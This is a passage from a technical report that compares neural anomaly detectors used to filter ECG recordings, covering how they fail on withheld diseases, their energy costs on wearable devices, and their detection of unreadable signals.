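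### What a variational autoencoder adds

In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code, and the decoder rebuilds the recording from a random draw with those values. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty, multiplied by a weight that Ibrahim and colleagues varied between 0.1 and 1.0. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the code's distribution is from a standard bell curve:

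½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. If a variational autoencoder used the same codes as the two-lead example, with σ = 1, the penalty would be 0.5 for the admissible recording and 12.5 for the marked ST elevation. But the ECG studies use only the rebuilding error as the score, so an extreme code does not itself raise a recording's score.

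Adding the penalty to the score would flag the ST elevation in this example. The penalty alone would miss the small disturbance, because (0, 2) has the same code as (1, 1). The two measures complement each other here, but may not in real networks. Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distances and densities in the code space don't always identify anomalies, since an encoder can give very different inputs the same code.

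### Hiding one time step at a time

Masked reconstruction hides the values that the network has to rebuild, so it cannot simply copy them. During training, Ibrahim and colleagues replace a random 5% of the 512 time steps with random values. A transformer, a network that can relate any part of its input to any other, learns to restore the original values from the signal on either side.

To score a recording, the system replaces the first time step, lets the network restore it and notes the error. It then puts the original value back and moves on to the second step, and so on to the last. The score is the sum of the 512 errors:

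s(x) = Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖²

where x̂ₜ is the restored value at time t. Each hidden step needs a separate run, so a wearable device that scored every ten-second recording would have to run the network about 51 times per second.

A hidden value can be easy to guess from its neighbours. Each time step covers about 20 milliseconds, so even a QRS complex spans four or five steps. A raised ST segment also spans several steps, and if one of them is hidden, its neighbours still show the raised level. The network could therefore restore the value accurately without any training example of the disease. Hiding a longer stretch at once would remove this clue and need fewer runs, but the network would have to guess more of the signal, and its errors on admissible recordings would probably rise.

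### Partial noising and repair

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the developer takes an admissible recording x₀, picks a step t and mixes in random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so xₜ is almost pure noise at late steps. The network estimates the noise from xₜ and t. Training minimises the squared difference between the real noise and this estimate, ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖².

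To score a new recording, the system adds noise only up to an intermediate step, then removes it in small steps. The noise should erase abnormal details but leave the recording's general layout. Because the network trained only on admissible recordings, it should replace the missing details with typical ones. The anomaly score is the difference between the original recording and the repaired one.

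The result depends on the amount of noise. At ᾱ = 0.9, the recording with ST heights of (5, 5) becomes (4.7, 4.7) and the admissible one with (1, 1) becomes (0.95, 0.95), each with added noise of standard deviation 0.32. This noise is far too weak to hide the difference, so the network may restore the ST elevation along with everything else. At ᾱ = 0.1, the values are (1.6, 1.6) and (0.32, 0.32), with noise of standard deviation 0.95. The two recordings are now easy to confuse, so the network can reduce the elevation to an ordinary height. But the noise has also erased much of the admissible recording, which the network may rebuild incorrectly.

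The best amount of noising can differ between kinds of anomaly. *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection* trained diffusion models on images of the frequencies in clean ECGs. One model best separated static noise, which affects the whole recording, after 50 noising steps, but needed 300 for short bursts of noise. A filter for both unreadable signals and unfamiliar diseases has to use one compromise setting or compute several scores.

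Adding the noise takes a single calculation, but each denoising step requires one run of the network. Ibrahim and colleagues searched designs with 10 to 1,000 steps. In their 2026 hardware tests, every diffusion model they tried exceeded the microcontroller's memory. Diffusion models do not always need this much computation and memory. The final model in the noise study used only three denoising steps because it worked on a compressed version of the data and skipped most of the intermediate steps.

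### Normalizing flows and unfamiliar images with high density

A normalizing flow estimates how probable a recording is. It consists of a reversible function g that turns a recording x into a list z of the same length. Training makes the z values of admissible recordings follow a simple distribution p_Z, usually a standard bell curve in every dimension. The change-of-variables formula then gives the probability density of the recording itself:

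p_X(x) = p_Z(g(x)) · |det ∂g(x)/∂x|

The second factor measures how much g stretches or squeezes the space around x. If x is a single number and g(x) = 2x, g spreads points out by a factor of two, so the original points are twice as dense as the z values. The density at x = 0 is 2 × 0.40 = 0.80. Training maximises the average of log p_X over the admissible recordings, and the anomaly score is −log p_X(x). Running g once on x gives both factors.

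A flow can give unfamiliar inputs a higher density than the data it was trained on, even though its density must add up to 1 over all possible inputs and so can't be high everywhere. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) shows that a flow trained on pictures of clothing gives a higher density to handwritten digits. Another flow, trained on a broad collection of photographs, gave higher densities to celebrity portraits and pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs it was trained on.

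They trace the failure to coupling layers, the building blocks of many flows, including the type in the ECG studies. A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, u and v. It leaves u unchanged, uses it to compute a shift t(u) and a scale s(u), and replaces v with (v + t(u)) × exp(s(u)). The step is reversible because the shift and scale can be recomputed from u. The logarithm of the stretching factor is the sum of the values in s(u), so large scales raise the density. But a large scale also pushes z away from the centre of the bell curve, which lowers p_Z, unless t(u) nearly cancels v. The density is therefore high whenever the layer can accurately predict v from u.

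In images, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so a flow can predict one from the next whether the picture shows a shoe or a digit. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that early layers can store information about one half of an image in the other half for later layers to retrieve. Both mechanisms work on almost any smooth image. When they restricted the networks that compute t and s, the flow trained on clothing correctly gave lower densities to digits than to clothing. A flow trained on faces still gave slightly higher densities to house numbers than to faces.

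Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that the training objective can't rule out such failures. For any bounded density, finite training set and finite set of anomalies, there are regions around the training points small enough to hold less than half of the total probability. One can keep the density in those regions and move the rest of the probability close to the anomalies. The training objective has the same value for both densities because they are equal at every training point, but the new density can be arbitrarily high at the anomalies. Which of the two a flow comes closer to depends on its design. The proof doesn't mean that every trained flow fails, and flows can separate two sets of images if they train on examples of both.

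### Densities that depend on the units

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a model with the exact density of the data can fail to detect anomalies, because that density depends on how the data are represented.

Suppose that in some clinic the probability density of heart rate is 0.020 per beat per minute at 60 beats per minute and 0.008 at 120, so the faster rate looks less probable. The same patients can also be described by the time between beats in seconds, which is 60 divided by the heart rate. By the change-of-variables formula, the density per second is the density per beat per minute multiplied by the squared heart rate and divided by 60.

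| Heart rate | Density per beat per minute | Time between beats | Density per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.020 | 1.0 s | 1.20 |
| 120 | 0.008 | 0.5 s | 1.92 |

After the change of unit, the faster heart rate has the higher density, although the patients and the information about them are the same. If a filter withholds the recording with the lower density, the unit determines whose recording it withholds.

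Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is a reversible change of coordinates that makes each point's density equal to its score, so the points can be ranked by density in almost any order. They also prove that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution. An anomaly can therefore end up near the centre even if a flow turns the data into a perfect bell curve.

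These proofs show that misleading coordinates exist, but they don't show that voltages over time, the usual way to store an ECG, are misleading. Dividing all voltages by the same constant doesn't change how recordings rank by density, because it multiplies every density by the same factor. A non-linear change, such as one that compresses tall QRS peaks more than low P waves, can change the ranking.

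One answer is to divide the density by that of a background distribution, which describes what anomalies might look like. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the background density were 0.005 at both heart rates, the ratios would be 4 and 1.6 in either unit. The background is difficult to choose, however. Recordings of electrode and muscle noise could help to define one for noise, but an unfamiliar disease has no obvious candidate.

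### Scoring learned features instead of voltages

Kirichenko and colleagues detected unfamiliar images much better when they trained flows on features instead of pixels. They ran each image through a network already trained to classify a large collection of photographs and kept the 1,792 numbers it computes internally, which describe the image's content more than the colours of individual pixels. Flows trained on the features of faces or house numbers separated them from the other image collections with an AUC close to 1. A flow trained on the features of small photographs of animals and vehicles did worse, separating them from house numbers with an AUC of 0.73. Flows also gave higher densities to familiar data than to unfamiliar data in tables of measurements, where each column already has a meaning.

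Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the same approach for ECGs. The features would have to come from a network trained on heart data, and the diagnostic classifier is an obvious source. However, at least part of the classifier would then have to run before the filter, which gives up some of the energy saving. Its features are also meant to separate the known diagnoses, so they may leave out whatever distinguishes an unknown one. A network trained on ECGs without diagnostic labels would avoid this second problem but would add another model to the device.

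Le Lan and Dinh point out that their theoretical objection still applies to a short list of features with only relevant information, since one can re-express those features too. The success on images is therefore an experimental finding about particular features. The same is true of the reply by Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021), who report in *InFlow* that flows with an added attention mechanism detect outliers reliably without outliers in their training data.

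### Proofs, image experiments and conjectures about ECGs

The table sorts the weaknesses by the kind of evidence for them. The last column lists explanations that Ibrahim and colleagues proposed in 2025, after some detectors had done poorly on withheld diseases.

| Detector | Proved | Shown on images or artificial data | Conjectured for ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | Some designs allow a constant output | Large empty regions in the sphere | – |
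| Autoencoders | Linear ones rebuild some far-off points perfectly | Non-linear ones can do the same | They redraw subtle signs of disease |
| Masked reconstruction | – | – | Widespread changes spoil the context for filling gaps |
| Normalizing flow | Training doesn't fix the density of unfamiliar inputs, and even exact densities depend on the coordinates | Higher density for unfamiliar images | Plausible local patterns hide an abnormal whole |
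| Diffusion model | – | – | Ordinary noise leaves the slow parts of the signal intact |

A masked reconstruction network may fill gaps well only if the rest of the recording is reliable. If so, a local change should stand out against normal surroundings, whereas a disease that alters the whole recording also alters the information the network uses to fill the gap.

A diffusion model can reproduce a shift in the ST segment because the added noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while most of an ECG's power is at low ones. Fast details disappear quickly in the noise, but an ST shift lasts for several time steps of the recording, over which the noise partly averages out, so the network can recover it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest simplex noise, which varies more smoothly and would disturb the slow parts of the signal more.

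Ibrahim and colleagues also propose an explanation that doesn't depend on the type of detector. Without infarction or ST/T change, the training data still contain similar ECG changes from hypertrophy and conduction disturbance, which the detector may treat as ordinary. This would explain the lower AUCs for infarction and ST/T change, but they didn't check which of the similar changes remain in the training recordings.

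Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) describe the proposed mechanisms as possible explanations that their experiments do not establish. Some would be easy to test. If autoencoders reproduce signs of disease, the reconstructed ST segments of patients with a withheld disease should closely match the originals. If ordinary noise is the problem for diffusion models, a model using simplex noise should detect more of the withheld diseases at the same number of denoising steps.

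## Experiments with withheld diagnoses

Withholding a superclass from a detector's training data lets researchers measure how often the detector misses an unfamiliar disease. In 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues withheld four PTB-XL superclasses, one at a time: hypertrophy, conduction disturbance, ST/T change and infarction.

### Six detectors and four withheld diseases

In the infarction experiment, the infarction recordings were removed from folds 1 to 8, while folds 9 and 10 kept all their recordings. In the test, a recording with an infarction counts as unfamiliar even if it also shows a known disease. The AUC measures how well these recordings are separated from recordings of healthy hearts and of the three remaining diseases.

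For each detector, Ibrahim and colleagues trained 100 random designs three times each during the search, and they repeated the final evaluation five times. The largest designs they allowed take up about half a megabyte at one byte per parameter, which suits a small wearable device. The table gives the mean AUC of the best design for each disease, with the highest value in each column in bold. The last column is the average over the four diseases.

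| Detector | Hypertrophy | Conduction disturbance | ST/T change | Infarction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.798 | **0.769** | **0.678** | **0.692** | **0.734** |
| Masked reconstruction | **0.811** | 0.749 | 0.645 | 0.665 | 0.718 |
| Normalizing flow | **0.811** | 0.723 | 0.666 | 0.650 | 0.713 |
| Autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.656 | 0.616 | 0.591 | 0.661 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.781 | 0.652 | 0.617 | 0.579 | 0.657 |
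| Diffusion model | 0.764 | 0.607 | 0.576 | 0.518 | 0.616 |

Deep SVDD had the highest AUC for three diseases and was 0.013 below the best detector for hypertrophy. The diffusion model's AUC of 0.518 for infarction is barely better than guessing. The same detectors separated unreadable signals from readable ones almost perfectly, so the low AUCs are specific to detecting disease.

All six detectors performed best on hypertrophy and second best on conduction disturbance, with ST/T change and infarction behind. The choice of detector made little difference for hypertrophy, where the best and worst AUCs differ by 0.047, but more for infarction, where they differ by 0.174. Model size did not limit performance, since in most searches the AUC rose with the number of parameters at first and then levelled off, often well below the parameter limit.

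### The repeat in 2026

Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with the same diseases, folds and search limits. They also ran the networks on a microcontroller and measured the energy used per score. They left out the diffusion models, which did not fit in the device's memory. The last two columns show averages over the four diseases, first with no limit on energy and then with at most 10 millijoules (mJ) per score on the device's ordinary processor.

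| Detector | Hypertrophy | Conduction disturbance | ST/T change | Infarction | Average, no limit | Average, up to 10 mJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked reconstruction | 0.811 | 0.757 | 0.665 | **0.697** | **0.732** | – |
| Deep SVDD | 0.779 | **0.766** | 0.665 | 0.673 | 0.721 | **0.718** |
| Normalizing flow | 0.811 | 0.724 | 0.666 | 0.647 | 0.712 | 0.712 |
| Autoencoder | 0.781 | 0.655 | 0.615 | 0.590 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
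| Variational autoencoder | 0.780 | 0.655 | 0.609 | 0.582 | 0.656 | 0.656 |

Masked reconstruction and Deep SVDD swapped places in the ranking. The average for masked reconstruction rose by about 0.015, mainly because of better results for infarction and ST/T change, while the average for Deep SVDD fell by nearly as much. The gap of 0.012 between them in 2026 is smaller than either shift, so the two experiments don't establish which recognises unfamiliar diseases better. The autoencoders were well behind in both experiments.

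The difference in energy and computing time is much clearer, because masked reconstruction needs 512 runs per score. At its best result for hypertrophy, one score took more than 800 mJ, while the flow matched that AUC with less than 5 mJ. Computing one 800 mJ score every ten seconds would use an average of 80 milliwatts, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite a wireless ECG patch that uses 1 milliwatt in total. None of the masked reconstruction designs they plotted for the ordinary processor finished a score within ten seconds, so a device running them on that processor could not keep up with incoming recordings.

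No masked reconstruction design met even a 100 mJ limit for all four diseases. Deep SVDD had the highest average under every energy limit tested on the ordinary processor, including 0.689 at 1 mJ. It is the better choice for a battery-powered device because masked reconstruction uses far too much energy for its small lead. A hospital server that scores one recording at a time would not have this energy constraint.

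### What an AUC of 0.7 means at a usable threshold

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many unfamiliar recordings a filter with an AUC of 0.7 would catch at a given threshold. Suppose the scores of admissible recordings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of unfamiliar recordings follow a bell curve of the same width with mean d. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

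where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For an AUC of 0.7, d is 0.74, so the two curves overlap heavily. A threshold of 1.28 withholds 10% of the admissible recordings. The share of unfamiliar recordings above it is 1 − Φ(1.28 − 0.74), which is 29%.

| AUC | Unfamiliar recordings caught at 10% false rejections | False rejections needed to catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 11% | 89% |
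| 0.60 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.70 | 29% | 71% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.86 | 60% | 40% |

The same calculation for Deep SVDD's 2025 results gives 46% for hypertrophy, 40% for conduction disturbance, 28% for infarction and 26% for ST/T change. The diffusion model would withhold about 11% of infarctions, compared with 10% for a filter that withheld recordings at random.

Suppose a clinic records 1,000 ECGs, 50 of them from patients with an unfamiliar disease, and uses a filter with an AUC of 0.7. If the filter is set to reject 10% of admissible recordings, it withholds 95 of them and about 15 of the unfamiliar ones. The roughly 35 other unfamiliar recordings go on to the classifier. Catching 45 of the 50 would mean withholding about 670 of the 950 admissible recordings, so the classifier would receive only about 285 of the 1,000 ECGs.

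The estimate assumes that scores follow bell curves, which real scores may not, and neither paper by Ibrahim and colleagues gives enough detail to check it for their detectors. *A lightweight and robust method for electrocardiogram anomaly detection and localization* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different ECG detector, with an AUC of 0.860, for which the estimate can be checked. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the bell-curve model predicts that this detector catches 60% of abnormal recordings, and the published results show about 64%. To catch 90%, the detector needs a 46% false-alarm rate, compared with the 40% predicted. Errors of this size would not change the conclusion for an AUC of 0.7.

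### Do ST/T changes remain in the training data?

In 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues attributed the low AUCs for infarction and ST/T change mostly to the fact that hypertrophy and conduction disturbance cause similar ECG changes in the training data. This effect may be even stronger when infarction is withheld, because recordings with ST/T change then also stay in the training data.

All the detectors ranked the diseases similarly, which fits this explanation. They score recordings in very different ways, so the cause probably lies in the data.

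Hypertrophy is easy to detect when withheld, even though it overlaps with ST/T changes. The remaining ST/T change recordings make its sloping ST segments look familiar, but its high voltage remains unfamiliar, just as a wide QRS complex does when conduction disturbance is withheld. The ST/T class may have no comparable distinguishing sign.

Ibrahim and colleagues also excluded recordings that had a hypertrophy or conduction label alongside the withheld one, which weakens the explanation. If the annotators consistently gave the ST/T label to hypertrophy patients with altered ST segments, those patients' recordings would have been excluded too. Only changes that the annotators left unlabelled, or coded solely as part of the other diagnosis, would remain. In 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues called the explanation plausible but not established.

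The 2026 experiment also showed that the difficulty depends on the method. The diagnostic classifier's rejection scores did better on ST/T change than any unsupervised detector trained on the same recordings. Overlap could still partly explain the difficulty, since those scores reflect the classifier's uncertainty about the known diagnoses, not how unusual the waveform is.

High voltage may be a simpler reason why hypertrophy was easiest to detect. At the same relative accuracy, doubling a recording's amplitude quadruples an autoencoder's squared reconstruction error. This could explain how even the weakest detectors reached AUCs of 0.76 to 0.78 for hypertrophy, assuming that preprocessing preserves voltage differences between recordings. Researchers could test this without training anything, by using each recording's mean squared voltage as its anomaly score. If this alone gave an AUC near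 0.78, the detectors' success with hypertrophy would be little evidence that they can recognise other diseases.

A direct test of the overlap explanation would change the training data and keep the test fixed. With ST/T change withheld, a cardiologist or a measurement program would first mark every remaining training recording that has an altered ST segment or T wave, whatever its label. The researchers would then train the same detector design on three sets of data:

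- all the remaining recordings
- the remaining recordings without the marked ones
- the remaining recordings without an equal number of unmarked ones, chosen at random from the same diagnoses

The last set controls for the loss of data. If overlap is the cause, the AUC should rise clearly for the detector trained without the marked recordings and stay about the same for the control. If both change equally, overlap is not the cause or is at most a small part of it.

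The admissible recordings in this test should have no ST/T changes. A detector that had never trained on such changes would also give high anomaly scores to hypertrophy patients who have them, and these false alarms could hide the improvement.

A filter has to accept patients with hypertrophy, because the classifier handles that diagnosis. If overlap proves to be the cause, making detectors more sensitive to ST/T changes would mostly produce more false rejections. A useful detector would have to recognise unusual combinations, such as a sloping ST segment without the high voltage that normally accompanies it in hypertrophy. If the test did not confirm the overlap, detectors of the existing kind would have more room to improve.

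### Detectors trained on healthy hearts alone

Many published ECG anomaly detectors have higher AUCs than the ones above, but they train only on healthy recordings and treat every disease as an anomaly. In *Outlier Detection in ECG* (2023), Atamny, Saguner and colleagues define an outlier as an abnormal ECG, usually from a sick person. They trained most of their models on 5,699 PTB-XL recordings and tested them on 13,901 others. Their variational autoencoder did best, with an AUC of 0.88 when they scored recordings by squared error. The other five models' best AUCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.80.

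Variational autoencoders produced nearly opposite patterns across diseases in the two kinds of study. The ranges in the table come from two ways of measuring reconstruction error.

| Disease | Atamny and colleagues, trained on healthy hearts | Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), trained on healthy hearts and three diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 0.54–0.60 | 0.781 |
| Conduction disturbance | 0.85–0.89 | 0.652 |
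| ST/T change | 0.79–0.81 | 0.617 |
| Infarction | 0.77–0.80 | 0.579 |

The columns answer different questions. The AUC of 0.80 for infarction measures how well the detector separates infarctions from healthy hearts. The AUC of 0.579 measures how well it separates them from a mixture of healthy hearts and other diseases. When a test has several groups of admissible recordings, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs against each group, weighted by the group's size. With infarction withheld, about 58% of the admissible PTB-XL recordings are normal. If a detector separated infarctions from normal recordings with an AUC of 0.80 but could only guess between infarctions and known diseases, its overall AUC would be

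0.58 × 0.80 + 0.42 × 0.50 = 0.67

This is close to Deep SVDD's actual results of 0.692 and 0.673. Ibrahim and colleagues could check whether their detectors behave this way by using their existing scores to calculate the two AUCs separately.

The higher values for infarction and ST/T change in the healthy-only column fit the overlap explanation, since no other disease in the training data could make altered ST segments look familiar. But the training data and the comparison group changed together, so the table can't separate their effects. Atamny and colleagues also used raw signals, did not tune their models and split the recordings by their position in the file, so one patient's recordings could be in both the training and test data.

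The low AUC for hypertrophy is evidence against the voltage explanation, because raw signals keep their full height and should have produced a large squared error. The results may conflict because the two studies grouped patients differently. Atamny and colleagues list mixed abnormalities separately, so their hypertrophy group probably contains only patients with that one diagnosis, while Ibrahim and colleagues counted every patient with a hypertrophy label, including those with other diseases. Their high AUC may partly come from unusual combinations of diseases. They could test this by scoring patients with only hypertrophy separately from those who also have other diseases.

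More recent work on healthy-only detection uses a shared benchmark with 8,167 normal PTB-XL recordings for training and 912 normal and 1,248 abnormal ones for testing. Zhou and colleagues hide a quarter of the signal at a time, in 0.25-second segments that are each long enough to cover a whole QRS complex, and score how well a network restores them. The network has about 398,000 parameters. Scoring a recording takes 36 runs, compared with 512 in the masked reconstruction method that Ibrahim and colleagues used. When Zhou and colleagues computed the training error on all segments, including the visible ones, the AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.731.

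Daci, Taleb-Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Temporal AutoEncoder for ECG Anomaly Detection*, reached an AUC of 0.872 on the same benchmark. Their network combines the voltages with information about how the signal's frequencies change over time. Without the frequency information, the AUC was 0.781. At the threshold they chose, the detector caught 80% of the abnormal recordings, and their precision figure implies that it also flagged about 20% of the normal ones. They excluded recordings that their signal-processing software could not handle from both training and testing. A filter in a clinic could not exclude such recordings, and the ones they dropped may have been among the hardest.

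Garreta Basora and Mulayim (2025), in *An Attention-Augmented VAE-BiLSTM Framework for Anomaly Detection in 12-Lead ECG Signals*, trained three autoencoders on about 8,900 normal recordings from PTB-XL and about 92,000 from MIMIC-IV, a large hospital database. They tested them on more than 2,000 recordings from a different source, a Chinese competition, and the AUCs were 0.77, 0.78 and 0.80. They also found that their filtering and rescaling weakened small ST deviations in an abnormal recording. The same could happen in any detector that cleans its input, including a filter meant to notice an unfamiliar cause of ST change.

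### Broad classes, one dataset and chosen designs

A superclass is a crude stand-in for an unfamiliar disease. Infarction accounts for a quarter of PTB-XL, and the conduction class covers several different faults. The unfamiliar diseases a classifier meets in use are more likely to be rare, and perhaps closely related to others in the training data. Researchers could imitate this by withholding one of the 71 detailed statements in PTB-XL, such as a single type of bundle branch block, and leaving related diagnoses in training. Detection would probably be harder for conduction faults that resemble each other, and might be easier for a rare pattern unlike any other. The average AUC over four superclasses doesn't show how well a filter would do in either case.

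All four experiments also use only PTB-XL, with recordings from one manufacturer's devices. At another hospital, a detector might give high scores to admissible recordings because the equipment or patients differ, which would increase false rejections. Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure this effect.

The standard deviations in both papers, most of them below 0.01, reflect repeated training runs on the same recordings and leave out the uncertainty from testing on one particular group of patients. Fold 10 should contain about a tenth of the infarction recordings, or roughly 550. With that many, the margin of error for an AUC near 0.7 is about ±0.03 by a standard formula. Comparisons between detectors on the same patients are somewhat more precise, but small differences in the tables still deserve little weight.

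All the AUCs are optimistic because Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) picked the best designs by their results on the test data. If 100 designs were equally good, and chance moved each measured AUC by about 0.01, the best of them would on average appear 0.025 better than it was. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend choosing designs on validation data, then testing them on an independent group of patients.

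That recommendation leaves another problem, because Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) chose a separate design for each withheld disease, which developers can't do for a disease they don't know about. Their Deep SVDD filters had 15,360 parameters for infarction and 140,672 for ST/T change. The table's average combines the best result for each disease, so no single design they tested can have a higher average. A fairer test would choose the design using some withheld diseases and measure it on another. For example, developers could pick the network that best detects hypertrophy and conduction disturbance, retrain it without infarction recordings, and report its AUC for infarction.

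## Experiments with unreadable signals

The detectors that often missed withheld diseases were much better at detecting unreadable signals in BUT QDB, a dataset of wearable recordings that experts graded from class 1 (clear) to class 3 (unreadable).

### The test on wearable recordings

In 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues trained each detector on data from people whose recordings contained only classes 1 and 2, and tested it on data from other people, whose recordings also contained class 3. They counted a ten-second window as unreadable if at least one second of it was class 3, which was true of about 16.5% of the test windows. They repeated the test in 2026 without the diffusion model. The table gives the AUC of the best design for each detector.

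| Detector | AUC, 2025 | AUC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| Autoencoder | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.975 | 0.976 |
| Masked reconstruction | 0.971 | 0.970 |
| Diffusion model | 0.957 | – |

In the 2025 search, nearly every design came close to an AUC of 1.0 at detecting unreadable signals, however few parameters it had. The best autoencoder in 2026 needed 10.8 kilobytes of working memory and used about 10 milliseconds and less than 0.1 mJ per score. For infarction, the best autoencoder needed 256.4 kilobytes and still had a much lower AUC.

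Small differences in AUC between detectors matter on a device that scores 8,640 windows a day. *Assessing Electrocardiogram and Respiratory Signal Quality of a Wearable Device (SensEcho)* applied a quality algorithm to wearable recordings from 1,144 cases, and the median share of unacceptable signal was 4.0%. At that rate, about 346 windows a day would be unreadable. Under the bell-curve model used above for withheld diseases, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 would catch 90% of them while withholding about 185 readable windows, or half an hour of signal. To catch the same share, a detector with an AUC of 0.957 would withhold about 1,040 readable windows, or nearly three hours.

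The ranking is uncertain because BUT QDB has only 15 people, some of whom are in the training group. One badly attached electrode in the test group could change the AUCs by more than the difference between the leading detectors. As in the disease tests, the published standard deviations do not include this uncertainty.

The one-second rule also makes the result harder to interpret. A window with one bad second and nine good ones counts as unreadable, although nine seconds are enough to measure the heart rate. Such a window should also be among the hardest to detect, because most detectors average or sum the error over the full ten seconds. A separate AUC for windows with only one or two bad seconds would show whether the detectors can pick out short disturbances or score well because of windows that are noisy throughout.

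### Why the noise and disease results are not comparable

In 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues attributed the high AUCs to the large distortions that severe noise produces, which are far outside the range of acceptable ECGs. The grading also makes detection easier, because every training window has QRS complexes that an expert can find, while in class 3 windows an expert can't find them reliably. A detector therefore only has to pick up the absence of the signal's most prominent feature. A patient with a withheld disease still has QRS complexes, and the height, width or slope of the waves may differ in ways that known diseases also cause.

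The detector probably recognises noisy windows by their shape, not by height alone. For BUT QDB, Ibrahim and colleagues used instance normalisation, which usually means rescaling each window by its own average and spread. A window in which everything is ten times taller then looks the same as before. If an electrode movement causes a 5-millivolt swing in a window with 1-millivolt QRS complexes, rescaling shrinks the QRS complexes until they nearly disappear, and the detector would respond to this change of shape.

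In 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues warned against concluding that noise is inherently easier to detect than disease, because the two tests differ in several ways.

| | Noise test | Disease tests |
|---|---|---|
| Source | BUT QDB, recorded during daily life | PTB-XL, recorded at rest |
| Leads | 1 | 12 |
| Rescaling | Instance normalisation | Z-score normalisation |
| Admissible | Signal quality of class 1 or 2 | Healthy hearts and three known diseases |
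| Anomaly | At least one second of class 3 | Any recording with the withheld label |

The kinds of recording a filter must accept may matter most. The participants in BUT QDB had no diagnoses, according to *Wearable Electrocardiogram Quality Assessment Using Wavelet Scattering and LSTM*, so the detectors only had to learn what ECGs from healthy hearts look like. A filter in front of a diagnostic classifier must also accept recordings that show infarctions and conduction faults, and this greater variety could make noise harder to recognise.

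A fair comparison would use one detector and one group of patients. Researchers could train the detector on PTB-XL with one disease withheld, add noise to some of the test recordings, and report separate AUCs for the noise and for the disease. The simulations of the whole system add noise to PTB-XL, but they measure the combined effect of the noise and the withheld disease.

The BUT QDB test also can't be used to compare the detectors with a classifier's own uncertainty, because merging classes 1 and 2 and withholding class 3 leaves only one category, which is too few to train a classifier.

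### Signals in which only the QRS complex is reliable

The test counts class 2 signals as admissible, but many diagnoses need details that a class 2 signal doesn't show. *Signal Quality Analysis for Long-Term ECG Monitoring Using a Health Patch* describes this middle grade as one where the QRS duration can't be made out and the interval between the P wave and the QRS complex is unclear. The table compares this with what a reader needs for each diagnosis.

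| Diagnosis | What the reader needs | Available in class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast or slow heart rate | Spacing of the QRS complexes | Yes |
| Atrial fibrillation | Irregular spacing and missing P waves | Spacing only |
| Conduction disturbance | Width of the QRS complex | Not reliably |
| ST/T change | ST segment and T wave | Not reliably |
| Infarction | ST segment and Q wave | Not reliably |

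A filter could therefore have an AUC of 1.0 in this test and still pass every class 2 signal to a classifier that detects infarctions. The noise might hide a raised ST segment or imitate one, and the classifier would still output a result. This isn't a flaw if the classifier only measures heart rate or detects irregular rhythms, because class 2 signals are readable enough for those tasks.

A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because the detectors trained on class 2 windows and learned to give them low scores. Lowering the threshold would make the filter start to withhold unusual windows from classes 1 and 2, while many class 2 windows would still pass. A filter for an infarction classifier would have to train on class 1 alone and treat class 2 as an anomaly. Neither paper by Ibrahim and colleagues tests this version, which would probably give a lower AUC because the normal and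 anomalous groups would be much more alike.

A system could also treat the middle grade separately. The *VitalDB Arrhythmia Database*, a collection of ECGs recorded during surgery, flags stretches as "bad signal quality" when the QRS complexes are visible but their shape is obscured. These stretches can still have a rhythm label, because the rhythm is readable. A separate "noise" label marks stretches where the QRS complexes can't be detected. A filter could do the same with two thresholds. Signals between them would go to the classifier, which would report the rhythm but omit any diagnosis that depends on the ST segment.

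### Methods built to measure signal quality

*Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection* provides the strongest evidence that a detector can recognise the middle grade. The researchers trained diffusion models on 209,781 single leads from PTB-XL with no noise annotation. The models repaired partly noised images of each lead's frequencies, and the researchers took a close match with the original image as a sign of a clean signal.

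The experiments compared the final model with eight rule-based quality indices and a neural network. A rule-based index is a formula that needs little or no training. One kind measures how much of the signal's power lies at the frequencies of the QRS complex, and another measures how similar the heartbeats are to each other.

The table gives the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the clean signals' scores would have to shift to match the noisy signals' scores. It is measured in standard deviations of the scores, and a larger distance means better separation between clean and noisy signals.

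| Noise | Diffusion model | Eight rule-based indices | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, static noise | 0.857 | 0.023–0.483 | 0.127 |
| PTB-XL, short bursts | 0.724 | 0.049–0.404 | 0.226 |
| BUT QDB, moderate | 1.271 | 0.182–0.678 | 0.477 |
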